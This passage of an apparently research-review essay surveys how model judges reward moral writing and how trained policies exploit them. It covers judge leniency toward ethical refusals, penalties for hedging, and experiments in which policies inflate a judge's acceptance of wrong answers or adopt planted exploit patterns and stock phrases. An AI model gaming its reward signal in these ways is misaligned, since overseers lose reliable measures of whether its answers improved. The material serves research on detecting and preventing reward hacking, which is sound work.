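Another obvious remedy is to tell the judge to be fair, which the prompt for a simulated idealized rater already does. Li and colleagues tested such an instruction on answers that people had already compared, some of them written by models that had learned from GPT-4's text. The rate at which the judge wrongly favoured those models exceeded the rate for their competitors by 17.8 percentage points without the instruction and 18.3 with it. Adjusting the scores using a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but this correction needs a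 reference for estimating the bias, and people dispute whether human verdicts can serve as one on contested moral questions.

### From a fixed judge to a policy in training

All these audits test the judge on a fixed set of answers, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones. An audit of the judge alone can't show how much those new answers will vary in the feature the judge favours, or whether the policy will produce a phrasing that no auditor included.

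Li and colleagues came nearest to this when they trained students with DPO on GPT-4o's and Gemini's choices between two answers instead of on text those models had written. The average leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. This suggests that a judge's verdicts transmit its preferences less strongly than its writing does, at least over one short round of training. But the pairs were fixed in advance, so the students couldn't try new phrasings and learn to use the ones that scored well.

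## Audits of the moral style that judges and people reward

Even a judge from another model family can reward a style of writing. In moral answers, the features likely to affect its scores are refusals on ethical grounds, caveats, hedging, length, stock phrases and moral vocabulary. Researchers have measured some of these on moral or ethically sensitive text. For the others, the evidence comes from factual questions and general chat, and some of it contradicts the common assumption that judges score cautious answers higher.

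### Refusals on ethical grounds

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared how people and model judges treat refusals, the most cautious reply to a sensitive request. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B were the model judges. Pasch distinguished ethical refusals, which cite harm or social norms, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no access to live data.

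Users penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges, Llama and GPT-4o, penalized technical refusals more. With Llama as the judge, an ethical refusal lowered a reply's win rate by 23 percentage points and a technical refusal by 29. Llama was more lenient than users towards ethical refusals and harsher towards technical ones. GPT-4o was also more lenient than users towards ethical refusals, but technical refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o as with users.

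Pasch calls this leniency a moderation bias and warns of a feedback loop in which models' preferences, rather than users', shape later models. That may be right, but both judges still penalized ethical refusals, and by the covariance result, a feature that goes with lower reward becomes rarer. A policy trained on these verdicts would therefore probably refuse less over time, though more slowly than one trained on users' votes. Refusals would become more common only on questions where the judge prefers a refusal to an answer, and an average over all questions can't show how many of those there are.

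The gap doesn't show that the judges are wrong, and Pasch doesn't claim that it does. A refusal may protect someone other than the person asking, so that person's vote is weak evidence about whether the refusal was justified. Pasch suspects that the judges' safety training explains their leniency but didn't observe that training. The study also provides little evidence about dilemmas, where the user is usually asking for advice rather than for something a model might withhold.

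### Caveats and hedging

Pasch also looked at disclaimers, where the model answers the question but adds an ethical caution. When users judged the replies, disclaimers lowered the win rate by 6.6 to 9.8 points. The drop was slightly smaller when GPT-4o judged and slightly larger when Llama did. This is the closest available measurement of how judges treat caveats on ethically sensitive text, and it suggests that caveats slightly reduce a reply's chance of winning. But the replies with disclaimers may have been worse in other ways, since nobody compared the same reply with and without one. The result also may not apply to admissions that two values are hard to weigh, which are different from warnings that something is illegal.

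Experiments on factual questions do compare the same answer with and without a hedge. For *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers took answers that people had already marked right or wrong and had GPT-4o add phrases such as "I'm not sure". Human annotators then checked and corrected the results. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and decided whether it was correct. Because the judges had the reference answer, they had no need to treat a hedge as a clue. These are the results for answers that GPT-4 had written:

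| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain | Right answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers accepted, plain | Wrong answers accepted, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Hedging made four of the five judges accept fewer answers, both right and wrong. GPT-4o's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, fell from 17.9% to 11.4%, but its acceptance rate for right answers also fell by 19 percentage points. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of both.

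That exception disappeared when the judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to the same instruction. If only the right answer contained a hedge, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.3%, GPT-4o's from 93.3% to 88.3%, and Llama 3 70B's from 88.5% to 72.0%. Phrases expressing confidence also tended to make the judges favor an answer less, though the effect was smaller than for hedges, so the judges generally preferred plain statements to either.

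The effect was large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's replies over those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's replies. Hedges barely affected people's judgments. Nine annotators judged 100 of the factual answers, with three people assigned to each version, and were 87.3% accurate on the plain answers and 87.0% accurate on the hedged ones.

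These results may not carry over to moral questions, and the effect could reverse. A factual question has an answer, so "I'm not sure" can sound like a failure to know it. On a dilemma, a judge prompted to be wise might treat the same words as a sign of humility. None of these experiments included a dilemma, so developers can't assume from them that hedging raises or lowers a moral judge's scores. Larger judges were also generally less sensitive to the added phrases, so later models may react less.

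If moral judges penalize hedging, the policy would learn to sound more certain than its reasons justify. In the case of Saturday's drive, it might drop the useful caveat about reporting the friend to the licensing authority and keep only the firm advice to warn the parents. A developer who expects reward hacking to produce vague, heavily qualified answers could easily mistake this shorter, more decisive answer for an improvement.

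### Length and stock phrases

Most of the evidence about how judges respond to length and stock phrases comes from general chat. Pasch cites Ye and colleagues' *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) as earlier evidence that judges respond to tone, length and confidence. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) compared judges' preferences among models with the models' results on SOS-Bench, a large collection of more concrete tests that they assembled. They found that the preferences didn't correlate with measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following, and concluded that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

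Judges neglect safety in one study and favour ethical refusals more than users do in the other, perhaps because they respond to cautious wording. A judge can recognise a refusal that mentions harm as cautious from its first sentence, but to tell whether a reply is safe, it has to work out what someone could do with it. Neither study tested this explanation. If correct, it would matter for moral training, because a policy can learn to mention harm without getting better at avoiding it.

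None of these studies measured whether a judge gives extra credit for a sentence such as "Trust is the foundation of friendship". Li and colleagues' rewriting experiment makes it plausible that such sentences help with some judges, because neutralizing tone and rhythm reduced preference leakage. But that experiment used general questions, and a sentence that sounds natural in moral advice might seem out of place in a reply about spreadsheets. It is just as uncertain whether judges reward length itself, since longer moral answers often contain more reasons.

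### Moral vocabulary and the considerations behind it

An answer about a dilemma can appeal to harm, fairness, loyalty or respect, and a judge may react to some of these more than others. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* (Chun, 2026), a workshop paper, distinguished which considerations affect a judge's score from how strongly they affect it. Forty models rated 3,032 social media comments about social groups on a scale from −5 (strongly harmful) to +5 (strongly supportive). Chun compared these ratings with human ratings of the same comments from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset.

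The method places each comment on six axes taken from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concern into types such as fairness and purity. For each target group, Chun estimated six weights that describe how the human ratings depend on the axes, and six more for each judge. Two numbers then compare the sets of weights:

orientation = ½ × (1 + cosine of the angle between the two sets)

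calibration error = √(average squared difference between matching weights)

Orientation is 1 if the judge weighs the considerations in the same proportions as people do, even if it reacts more or less strongly overall. Calibration error measures how far the judge's weights are from people's.

Suppose the human ratings depend only on fairness, with a weight of 0.2. A judge whose ratings also depend only on fairness, but with a weight of 0.6, has perfect orientation and a calibration error of 0.16. A second judge gives fairness no weight and purity a weight of 0.2. Its orientation is 0.5 and its calibration error is 0.12. An audit based only on calibration error would therefore rank the second judge higher, even though it responds to the wrong consideration.

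Judges came closest to the human scores when they did well on both measures. Thirteen of the forty judges did well on both in their median category, but twelve of these still weighed the wrong considerations at roughly the right strength for at least one target group. Among the closed models, these failures were concentrated in political categories. "Wrong" here means different from the people who rated the comments, and Chun says that the raters' weights aren't a universal moral standard.

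Chun also argues that orientation and calibration are tightly linked in people but more separable in models. A rise of 0.1 in orientation went with a fall in calibration error of about 0.13 among human annotators and about 0.03 among the model judges. "Separable" overstates the difference, because the two were still closely related in models. Orientation accounted for 76% of the variation in calibration error among the judges, compared with 56% among the people. Chun suggests that models learn moral concepts in pretraining and the strength of their reactions later, but the study was observational and can't confirm this.

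A judge that chooses between two pieces of advice could have the same fault as one that rates hateful comments, though the tasks differ, and a single agreement score would hide it. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found something similar using 500 items adapted from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. People and models judged each item and gave their grounds. The models often agreed with the majority's verdict, but they differed from people in how much they relied on harm, respect, promise-keeping, justice, desert and the relevance of excuses.

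Two judges might both favour warning the girl's parents before Saturday's drive, one citing the danger to the girl and the other citing respect for the parents. If those stated grounds reflect what affects their scores, the second judge will favour answers that talk about respect, and the policy will learn to talk about it in cases where it matters less. But the judges might have produced these explanations after reaching their verdicts some other way. Comparing the grounds would then show how the judges talk about morality but not what they reward.

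An audit that uses more judge models isn't necessarily more reliable. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues ask whether models reason morally or only sound as if they do. They collected more than 600 responses to six classic dilemmas from 13 models, and had a model judge sort them by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. They checked the scoring across three judge models, which can catch one judge's quirks, but all three could score the vocabulary of rights and principles as principled reasoning.

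### What human readers prefer

A developer who distrusts model judges could go back to asking people, but people also tend to rate models' moral writing highly, and it isn't clear why.

For *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were moral transgressions, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A university student wrote one passage in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the other. The students' passages were the best from a class of 68, while GPT-4's were its first responses. The participants didn't know that a machine had written any of the passages, and when asked who the writers were, only seven guessed that one was a machine.

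For each pair, participants said which passage or writer was more intelligent, more trustworthy, more virtuous and so on, or that they had no preference. GPT-4's lead is the number of pairs in which a participant chose it minus the number in which they chose the student:

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead, out of 10 pairs |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.96 |
| Rational | 2.40 |
| Agreement with the passage | 2.10 |
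| Trustworthy | 1.54 |
| Virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fair | 1.12 |
| Compassionate | 0.10 (not significant) |

A lead of about 3 could mean that someone chose GPT-4 six times, chose the student three times, and had no preference once. People clearly preferred GPT-4's passages, but not for their warmth. If style explains the preference, it was a formal, rational style, unlike the gentle tone of the long answer about Saturday's drive.

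Aharoni and colleagues limited some differences in style between GPT-4's passages and the students'. They corrected grammatical errors in both sets and removed phrases such as "In my opinion", which began almost all of GPT-4's passages. They also asked GPT-4 to stay under 600 characters, because its original answers were much longer than the students'. Its passages still averaged 405 characters, 25% more than the students' 324. They did not match the lengths exactly because they wanted to keep GPT-4's normal way of writing.

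The passages about the gunpoint robbery show why the result is hard to interpret. The student wrote that the robber hurt an innocent man and took money from a "hard-working person". GPT-4 wrote that he used force and intimidation and violated the victim's right to safety and autonomy. GPT-4's reason fits the case better, since threatening someone with a gun is wrong even if nobody is injured, and the description never mentions the victim's job. But GPT-4's passage also uses the vocabulary of an ethics textbook and ends with a remark about "a cycle of addiction and harm" that would fit many stories about drugs. A reader could prefer it for the better reason, the vocabulary, or both.

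GPT-4 may have reasoned better in the study, or it may only have sounded better. Its lead was larger on moral transgressions than on breaches of convention, and Aharoni and colleagues suggest that it may have given a more impartial and nuanced justification for its judgments of the moral transgressions. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, favors the second explanation, as its title indicates. Moral transgressions also give a writer more opportunity to use moral language, so GPT-4's larger lead on them is compatible with both explanations.

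The participants' explanations don't settle whether they preferred a passage for its style or its content. After learning that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of them identified the computer's passage more than half the time. About 70% said the passages differed in word choice, and the same share mentioned length. But they were explaining how they told the passages apart, not why they had earlier preferred one. Aharoni and colleagues accept that style and content may be hard to separate even in principle, because readers use word choice to work out what a writer means.

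Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, looked more closely at the role of wording. Thirty people and two models from the GPT-3.5 family gave yes-or-no verdicts, with reasons, on a range of scenarios. Another 153 people then guessed whether each response came from a person or a machine and said whether they agreed with it. These readers agreed more with the newer model than with people in dilemmas that involved personally harming someone, such as pushing a man off a bridge to save five others, but agreed more with people in scenarios with no moral stakes.

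Length, typos and first-person pronouns predicted whether readers thought a person or a machine had written a response, but these features weren't associated with agreement. This is evidence against the idea that people simply reward longer moral answers, at least for these older models. Style may still have affected agreement indirectly, because readers were less likely to agree with a response they believed a machine had written, whoever actually wrote it.

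A third explanation for the newer model's success is that readers liked its verdicts. Garcia and colleagues measured agreement by averaging readers' agreement with the verdict and with the reasons. In the personal dilemmas, this model endorsed sacrificing one person to save several less often than the human respondents did, and readers tended to disagree with responses that used the language of costs and benefits. They may have preferred the model because it opposed sacrificing the one person, whatever they thought of its reasoning or prose.

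### A model against a professional ethicist

Being rated above students is weak evidence of moral expertise, so Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, also compared a model with a professional. In their first study, as The Decoder reported, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of other people. The second study used 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in *The New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

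This is stronger evidence than a comparison with students, because the expert's reasoning should be good and the dilemmas are closer to the contested questions that moral training covers. When the work was still a preprint, Scientific American quoted its claim that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The same article reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution because the column's questions are so difficult.

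The raters had to judge expertise that most of them presumably lacked. Someone who can't tell whether advice is right may rely on how confident, organised or considerate it sounds. Appiah was also writing a newspaper column, whose readers may value a digression or an unexpected argument that lowers its ratings for clarity and trustworthiness. So GPT-4o may have given better advice, or its style may have better suited the rating questions. The study's title refers only to *perceived* expertise, which is what the ratings measure.

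Human ratings can still catch a gain that depends on a preference people don't share. If a policy's score rises because its judge is lenient towards ethical refusals, for example, users' votes should reveal the problem. Human ratings are much less useful when people and the judge favour the same style, which may happen often because developers trained many judge models on people's comparisons. A policy that learns to write like GPT-4's passage about the robbery could then score well with both its judge and a human panel, whether or not its advice has improved.

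## Training experiments where quality can be checked

To find out whether a judge's verdicts have improved a policy, researchers need a measure of quality that the judge can't affect. In school mathematics, a program can provide one by comparing each final answer with the known solution. Experiments in such domains show how far a reward can rise without any gain in quality and what habits the policy picks up, though they can't show how moral training would turn out.

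### A model that marks its own arithmetic

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about answers to problems from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then scored them without seeing the solutions. In the judging prompt, Zhou described the model as a strict grader and told it to solve each problem independently. Zhou then paired answers the model had accepted with answers it had rejected and used DPO to make the accepted ones more likely.

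Zhou also used a program to check the policy's final answers to 1,319 test questions against the published solutions, which never appeared in a prompt or affected the reward. Averaged over three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. Accuracy was low because Zhou had the policy answer in a terse format with extended reasoning switched off, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept.

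The judge's pass rate has two parts:

pass rate = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Before training, 20.9% of the answers were right. The judge accepted 96.4% of the right answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones, so its pass rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, training raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 91% but barely changed the share of right answers or the rate at which the judge accepted them. Almost all of the extra reward came from wrong answers. The acceptance rate for wrong answers also rose when Zhou scored them with a frozen copy of the original judge, so training had changed the answers and not only the judge.

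Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives the gap between what the judge reports and what is true. Since a pass rate can't exceed 1,

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

With accuracy at 0.209, the ceiling was 0.79, and the gap reached 0.74. When Zhou let the policy reason at length on a related set of problems, accuracy started at 0.84, and the gap reached only 0.09 against a ceiling of 0.16. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy started at 0.89 and no gap opened. Zhou presents the ceiling as a falsifiable prediction, but the gap could exceed it only if accuracy fell during training. The ceiling is still a useful measure of how much room a policy has to earn reward for wrong answers.

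Nobody can compute this ceiling for contested moral questions, and it doesn't limit how much tone can raise a graded score when the advice is right.

The judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not DPO itself. Zhou ran DPO on the same data with two different rewards. When the reward came from the judge, its verdicts inflated by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. When the reward was for matching the solution, the gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03.

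After training, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter on average than the ones that had fooled it before. They had a clear structure but faulty arithmetic, with no padding or odd formatting. The moral equivalent would be a well-organized argument with one faulty step, which is harder to spot than a stock phrase about trust.

### Related and unrelated judges

The policy and judge in this experiment were the same model, so other judges' verdicts on the same answers should show how much a judge's relation to the policy affects its verdicts. Zhou gave the answers from before and after training to two larger Qwen3 models and two models from other developers. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted. The last column divides the rise in that share after training by the largest rise possible for that judge.

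| Judge | Relation to the policy | Before | After | Rise | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Same model | 0.651 | 0.906 | 0.26 | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | Same series | 0.585 | 0.833 | 0.25 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | Same series | 0.569 | 0.766 | 0.20 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Unrelated | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.15 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unrelated | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.09 | 17% |

The more closely a judge was related to the policy, the more its acceptance of wrong answers rose. The policy's own model had the largest rise, followed by its larger siblings, then Gemma and Llama. But Gemma already accepted 76% of wrong answers before training, so its rate could rise by at most 24 percentage points. As a share of the possible increase, Gemma's rise was larger than either sibling's. Only Llama still looks resistant, and its acceptance of right answers also fell, from 75% to 65%. For the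 other judges, acceptance of right answers changed by less than two points.

Zhou interprets the blind spot as shared across model families. Of the 255 wrong answers that the Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges all newly accepted, 117 had been accepted by none of them before training. A panel requiring all three to agree still passed 55% of the wrong answers. On this view, a judge that isn't shown a solution can only assess how plausible an answer looks, and models from different developers judge plausibility in much the same way.

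Zhou also ran the experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge. Three of five runs showed the same inflation and two showed none. In the inflated runs, Gemma's acceptance of its own wrong answers rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, an increase of 21 to 28 points. The acceptance rate of an unrelated judge, Qwen, rose from 35% to 62% on one of those runs and to 64% on another, increases of 27 and 29 points. Gemma's increase was larger only as a share of the possible rise. These runs are therefore weak evidence of a family effect, because the result depends on how the increase is measured.

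Some models were much stricter judges than others, and they were not always more lenient toward their own family. At the start of training, Llama as both policy and judge accepted 13% of its own wrong answers, while it accepted 48% of Qwen's. Training then inflated Llama's verdicts less than Qwen's.

The wording of the judge's prompt could matter even more. Zhou had several judges select from 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and ran hidden tests on the programs they selected. On the same pool of programs, Llama's acceptance rate was 11 points below the true success rate under a strict instruction and 72 points above it under a lenient one. A prompt asking for the verdict of a wise and compassionate person might also change how strict a judge is.

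Among the three Qwen judges, the rise shrank as the judge got larger, which could reflect the judge's ability rather than its distance from the policy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, within a single family, policies hacked weaker judges faster. The only judge in the study smaller than the policy came from another family and solved the problems about as well as the policy, so the paper doesn't count it as a clean test of a weaker judge.

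Training against an unrelated judge didn't prevent the problem. When Zhou trained a Qwen policy on Llama's verdicts, the final gap was 0.40, compared with 0.61 for the policy trained on its own verdicts. Part of that difference existed before training. On the untrained policy's answers to the full test set, the gap works out to about 0.33 with Llama as the judge and 0.51 with the policy judging itself.

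So a policy can hack its reward on mathematics without a related judge, and it remains unclear whether a related judge speeds up the hacking. Mathematics may also be a poor domain for detecting a family effect, since Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage there.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou tried several ways to repair the judge. When told to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, the judge still had a false-positive rate of 0.719 on the hacked answers. Zhou then had the judge write down its own answer before comparing the two, and accepted the policy's answer only if they matched. This lowered the rate to 0.012, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

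Zhou's explanation is that seeing an answer anchors the judge to it. A judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. This judge got about 7% of the problems wrong when it solved them without seeing an answer. Its false-positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times its error rate, so it can't have been solving the problems independently, whatever it was instructed to do. Zhou describes the order of steps as the only difference between the two set-ups, but the acceptance rule also changed, from a score the judge chose to an exact match, which may account for some of the improvement.

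The remedy also works during training. In three runs, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed flat, so the change stopped the inflation without improving the policy's arithmetic.

The benefit of committing first depends on whether the judge can solve the problem. On the coding problems, committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that committing first eliminated the divergence between reward and correctness on a task where the judge's own program passed all three hidden checks. On another task, the judge's program scored 0.667 because it accepted badly formed durations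 that it should have rejected. The candidate programs settled at exactly 0.667 in one of two runs and ended higher in the other.

The judge's mistakes must also differ from the policy's, as Zhou acknowledges, and this is where using a judge from the same family could do the most harm. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) analyses an extreme case, in which a policy is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. If 60% of its answers to a question give the same wrong number and 20% give the right one, the reward is mistaken for 80% of the answers, because the wrong 60% earn it and the right 20% don't. The reward gets worse as more of the answers agree on the mistake. A judge from the same family that commits to an answer first could have much the same effect wherever it shares the policy's mistake.

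A policy can also learn to refuse questions it could have answered. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), this happens when the judge used in training rates a whole type of correct answer as doubtful.

For a moral question, the simplest version would have the judge write its own recommendation before reading the policy's answer, and give credit only if the two agree. Suppose the judge recommends warning the girl's parents before Saturday's drive. The long answer would then get no credit, however warm its tone, because it recommends another talk with the friend. This would remove much of the reward a policy can get through style.

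But the reward would now measure agreement with the judge, whether or not the judge was right. If the judge favoured breaking the promise, an answer that made a better case for keeping it than any the judge had considered would get no reward. A policy and judge from the same family might agree on most questions from the start. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same score, so training would act mainly on questions where some of the policy's answers differed from the judge's, and would push those answers towards the judge's view.

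The judge could instead commit to a list of points that a good answer must deal with, such as the friend's refusal and the fact that the parents don't know. Zhou mentions committed rubrics as future work for open-ended answers. People could check such a list against the user's question without settling the dilemma. The judge would still have to decide whether a paragraph really deals with the refusal, and a plausible sentence about it might pass.

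Some evidence suggests that having the judge reason first helps on open-ended tasks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against small Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict, and used a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard. All the policies eventually earned very high rewards from their own judges. When the larger model scored them, the policies trained by non-reasoning judges fell to a very low score, while those trained by reasoning judges peaked higher and then declined less severely. Because the standard is itself a model, this shows that the policies drifted less from a better judge's opinion, but not necessarily that they drifted less from good answers.

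### Which weakness a policy finds first

A judge usually has many weaknesses, and a policy won't exploit all of them. For Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the weakness that matters first is the one with the highest exposure:

exposure = how often the starting policy produces a pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

With 256 answers in each training step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts half the time leads to about five undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in only one answer in a thousand leads to about one every four steps, even if the judge always accepts it.

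Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems using crude patterns that had fooled model judges in earlier studies. The patterns included a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The judges often accepted some of these, even though they were given the reference answer. Only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from the starting policy, a small Qwen2.5 model, fit any of the 14 patterns, so the researchers added the patterns to a short round of fine-tuning at three different doses. They changed which pattern got which dose from one starting policy to the next. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often the judge accepted it.

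They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges. In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and was the one the policy produced most often in only two. In five runs, neither was true. Exploitation began sooner when exposure was higher, at a step roughly proportional to 1/exposure.

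In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In two of these runs, the judge accepted one pattern 90% of the time and the other 61%. The policy exploited the less accepted pattern first, having produced it far more often. In all six runs, exposure identified which pattern the policy exploited first.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can be a misleading guide to how easily policies will exploit it. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate on the policy's own answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs, but the original judge in only one of three.

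Exposure predicts only which weakness the policy exploits first. In several runs, a second pattern later replaced the first, and in each case the judge accepted the second more often. Once most answers in a group use the first pattern, only something with a higher acceptance rate can do better than average. An early audit could therefore find the first pattern but miss the one the policy ends up using.

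Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, seven showed exploitation on the hard problems and none on the easy ones. The reason lies in how GRPO scales rewards. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, the training value of each accepted answer is

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

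An answer gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one accepted in its group, but only 0.54 if it is one of six accepted answers. On hard problems, an answer that uses a successful trick is often the only one accepted. Moral judges usually give graded scores, but something similar should happen when one answer scores high and the rest score low. If a judge rarely gives high scores to answers to hard dilemmas, training would strongly reinforce a phrase that earns a high score on its own.

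Lyu and colleagues didn't test kinship, so its effect on exposure is an inference. Suppose a policy opens 20% of its moral answers by saying how difficult the situation is, and 1% with a proverb. A related judge wrongly accepts 40% of bad answers with the first opening and 5% of those with the second. An unrelated judge has these rates reversed. If the openings are just as common among the policy's bad answers, the first opening has an exposure of 8% with the related judge (20% × 40%). With the unrelated judge, the highest exposure is 1% (20% × 5%). The two judges have the same pair of error rates, but the related judge has the higher rate on the opening the policy uses more often.

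One reason to expect this is that models in a family share training that shapes both what they write and what they accept. Mahbub and Feng also found that judges were more likely to favour wrong answers they recognised as their own. Lyu and colleagues note that, outside a controlled experiment, a judge might accept a format the policy favours, so that both factors rise together. Their fine-tuning deliberately broke that link. But a shared family doesn't guarantee a high false-positive rate. Their most vulnerable judge was another Qwen2.5 model, while a much larger Qwen3.6 judge accepted almost nothing except the lone brace.

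These runs used one small policy and silly patterns, which were planted in about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. The need for planting is less of a worry for moral style, because a policy already trained as an assistant may well produce gentle openings and stock caveats often enough to be rewarded for them from the first step.

### Habits that accompany good answers

Wang and colleagues, whose split of a judge's score into quality, bias and noise underlies the theory above, studied preferences closer to those of a moral judge. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on following instructions and answering health questions. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a rubric, and a second copy added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a planted feature. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, a set format, and praise of the answer itself. The researchers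 recorded the score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the policy started raising one while lowering the other.

They counted hacking as starting at the step where the total reward had clearly separated from the clean score and the planted feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They also used an odds ratio to measure how closely each feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before hacking began. This ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a bad one does. If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones contain a blessing, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25.

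| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Set format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy found preferences with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues say that biases that occur alongside real success are easier to discover. They suggest this is because training reinforces a feature together with the good answers it appears in, as the covariance result would predict. But the highest ratios are barely above 1, so the table mainly shows that features concentrated in bad answers take longer to find. There are only six runs, although the order held when the researchers changed the size of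 the bonus.

The other two settings, blessings in the instruction task and the set format in health answers, produced no hacking, perhaps because those features were too rare there for the policy to discover in time.

Most habits spread quickly once the policy discovered them, except the set format, which Qwen3-4B produced in only 66% of attempts even when asked for it directly, compared with 99% for blessings and 95% for self-praise. A gentle moral tone is easy for an assistant model to produce, and it probably appears about as often in good advice as in bad. If so, a policy trained with a judge that favors this tone would discover that preference early and exploit it quickly.

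A developer who compared the trained model only with its starting point, or only on a general test, would have missed the damage. On HealthBench, the benchmark for the health task, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained with a preference for blessings scored 43.2, and the model trained without any planted preference scored 47.4. The model with the preference had improved slightly but missed most of the available gain. On Arena-Hard, a general test scored by another model judge, it scored 10.7, compared with 10.6 for the model trained without the preference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the habits it had learned also suited that judge.

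Comparing answers over time helps reveal such a habit. Monitors that examined training steps in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs, while automated agents that could compare early answers with later ones detected it in all six. For example, a blessing at the end of one health answer looks harmless, but it becomes suspicious if blessings were rare at step 20 and are very common by step 150.

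A rubric that stays the same throughout training gives the policy a fixed target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random part of the rubric at each step, which reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. The method raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on scientific ones.

### Stock openings and padding

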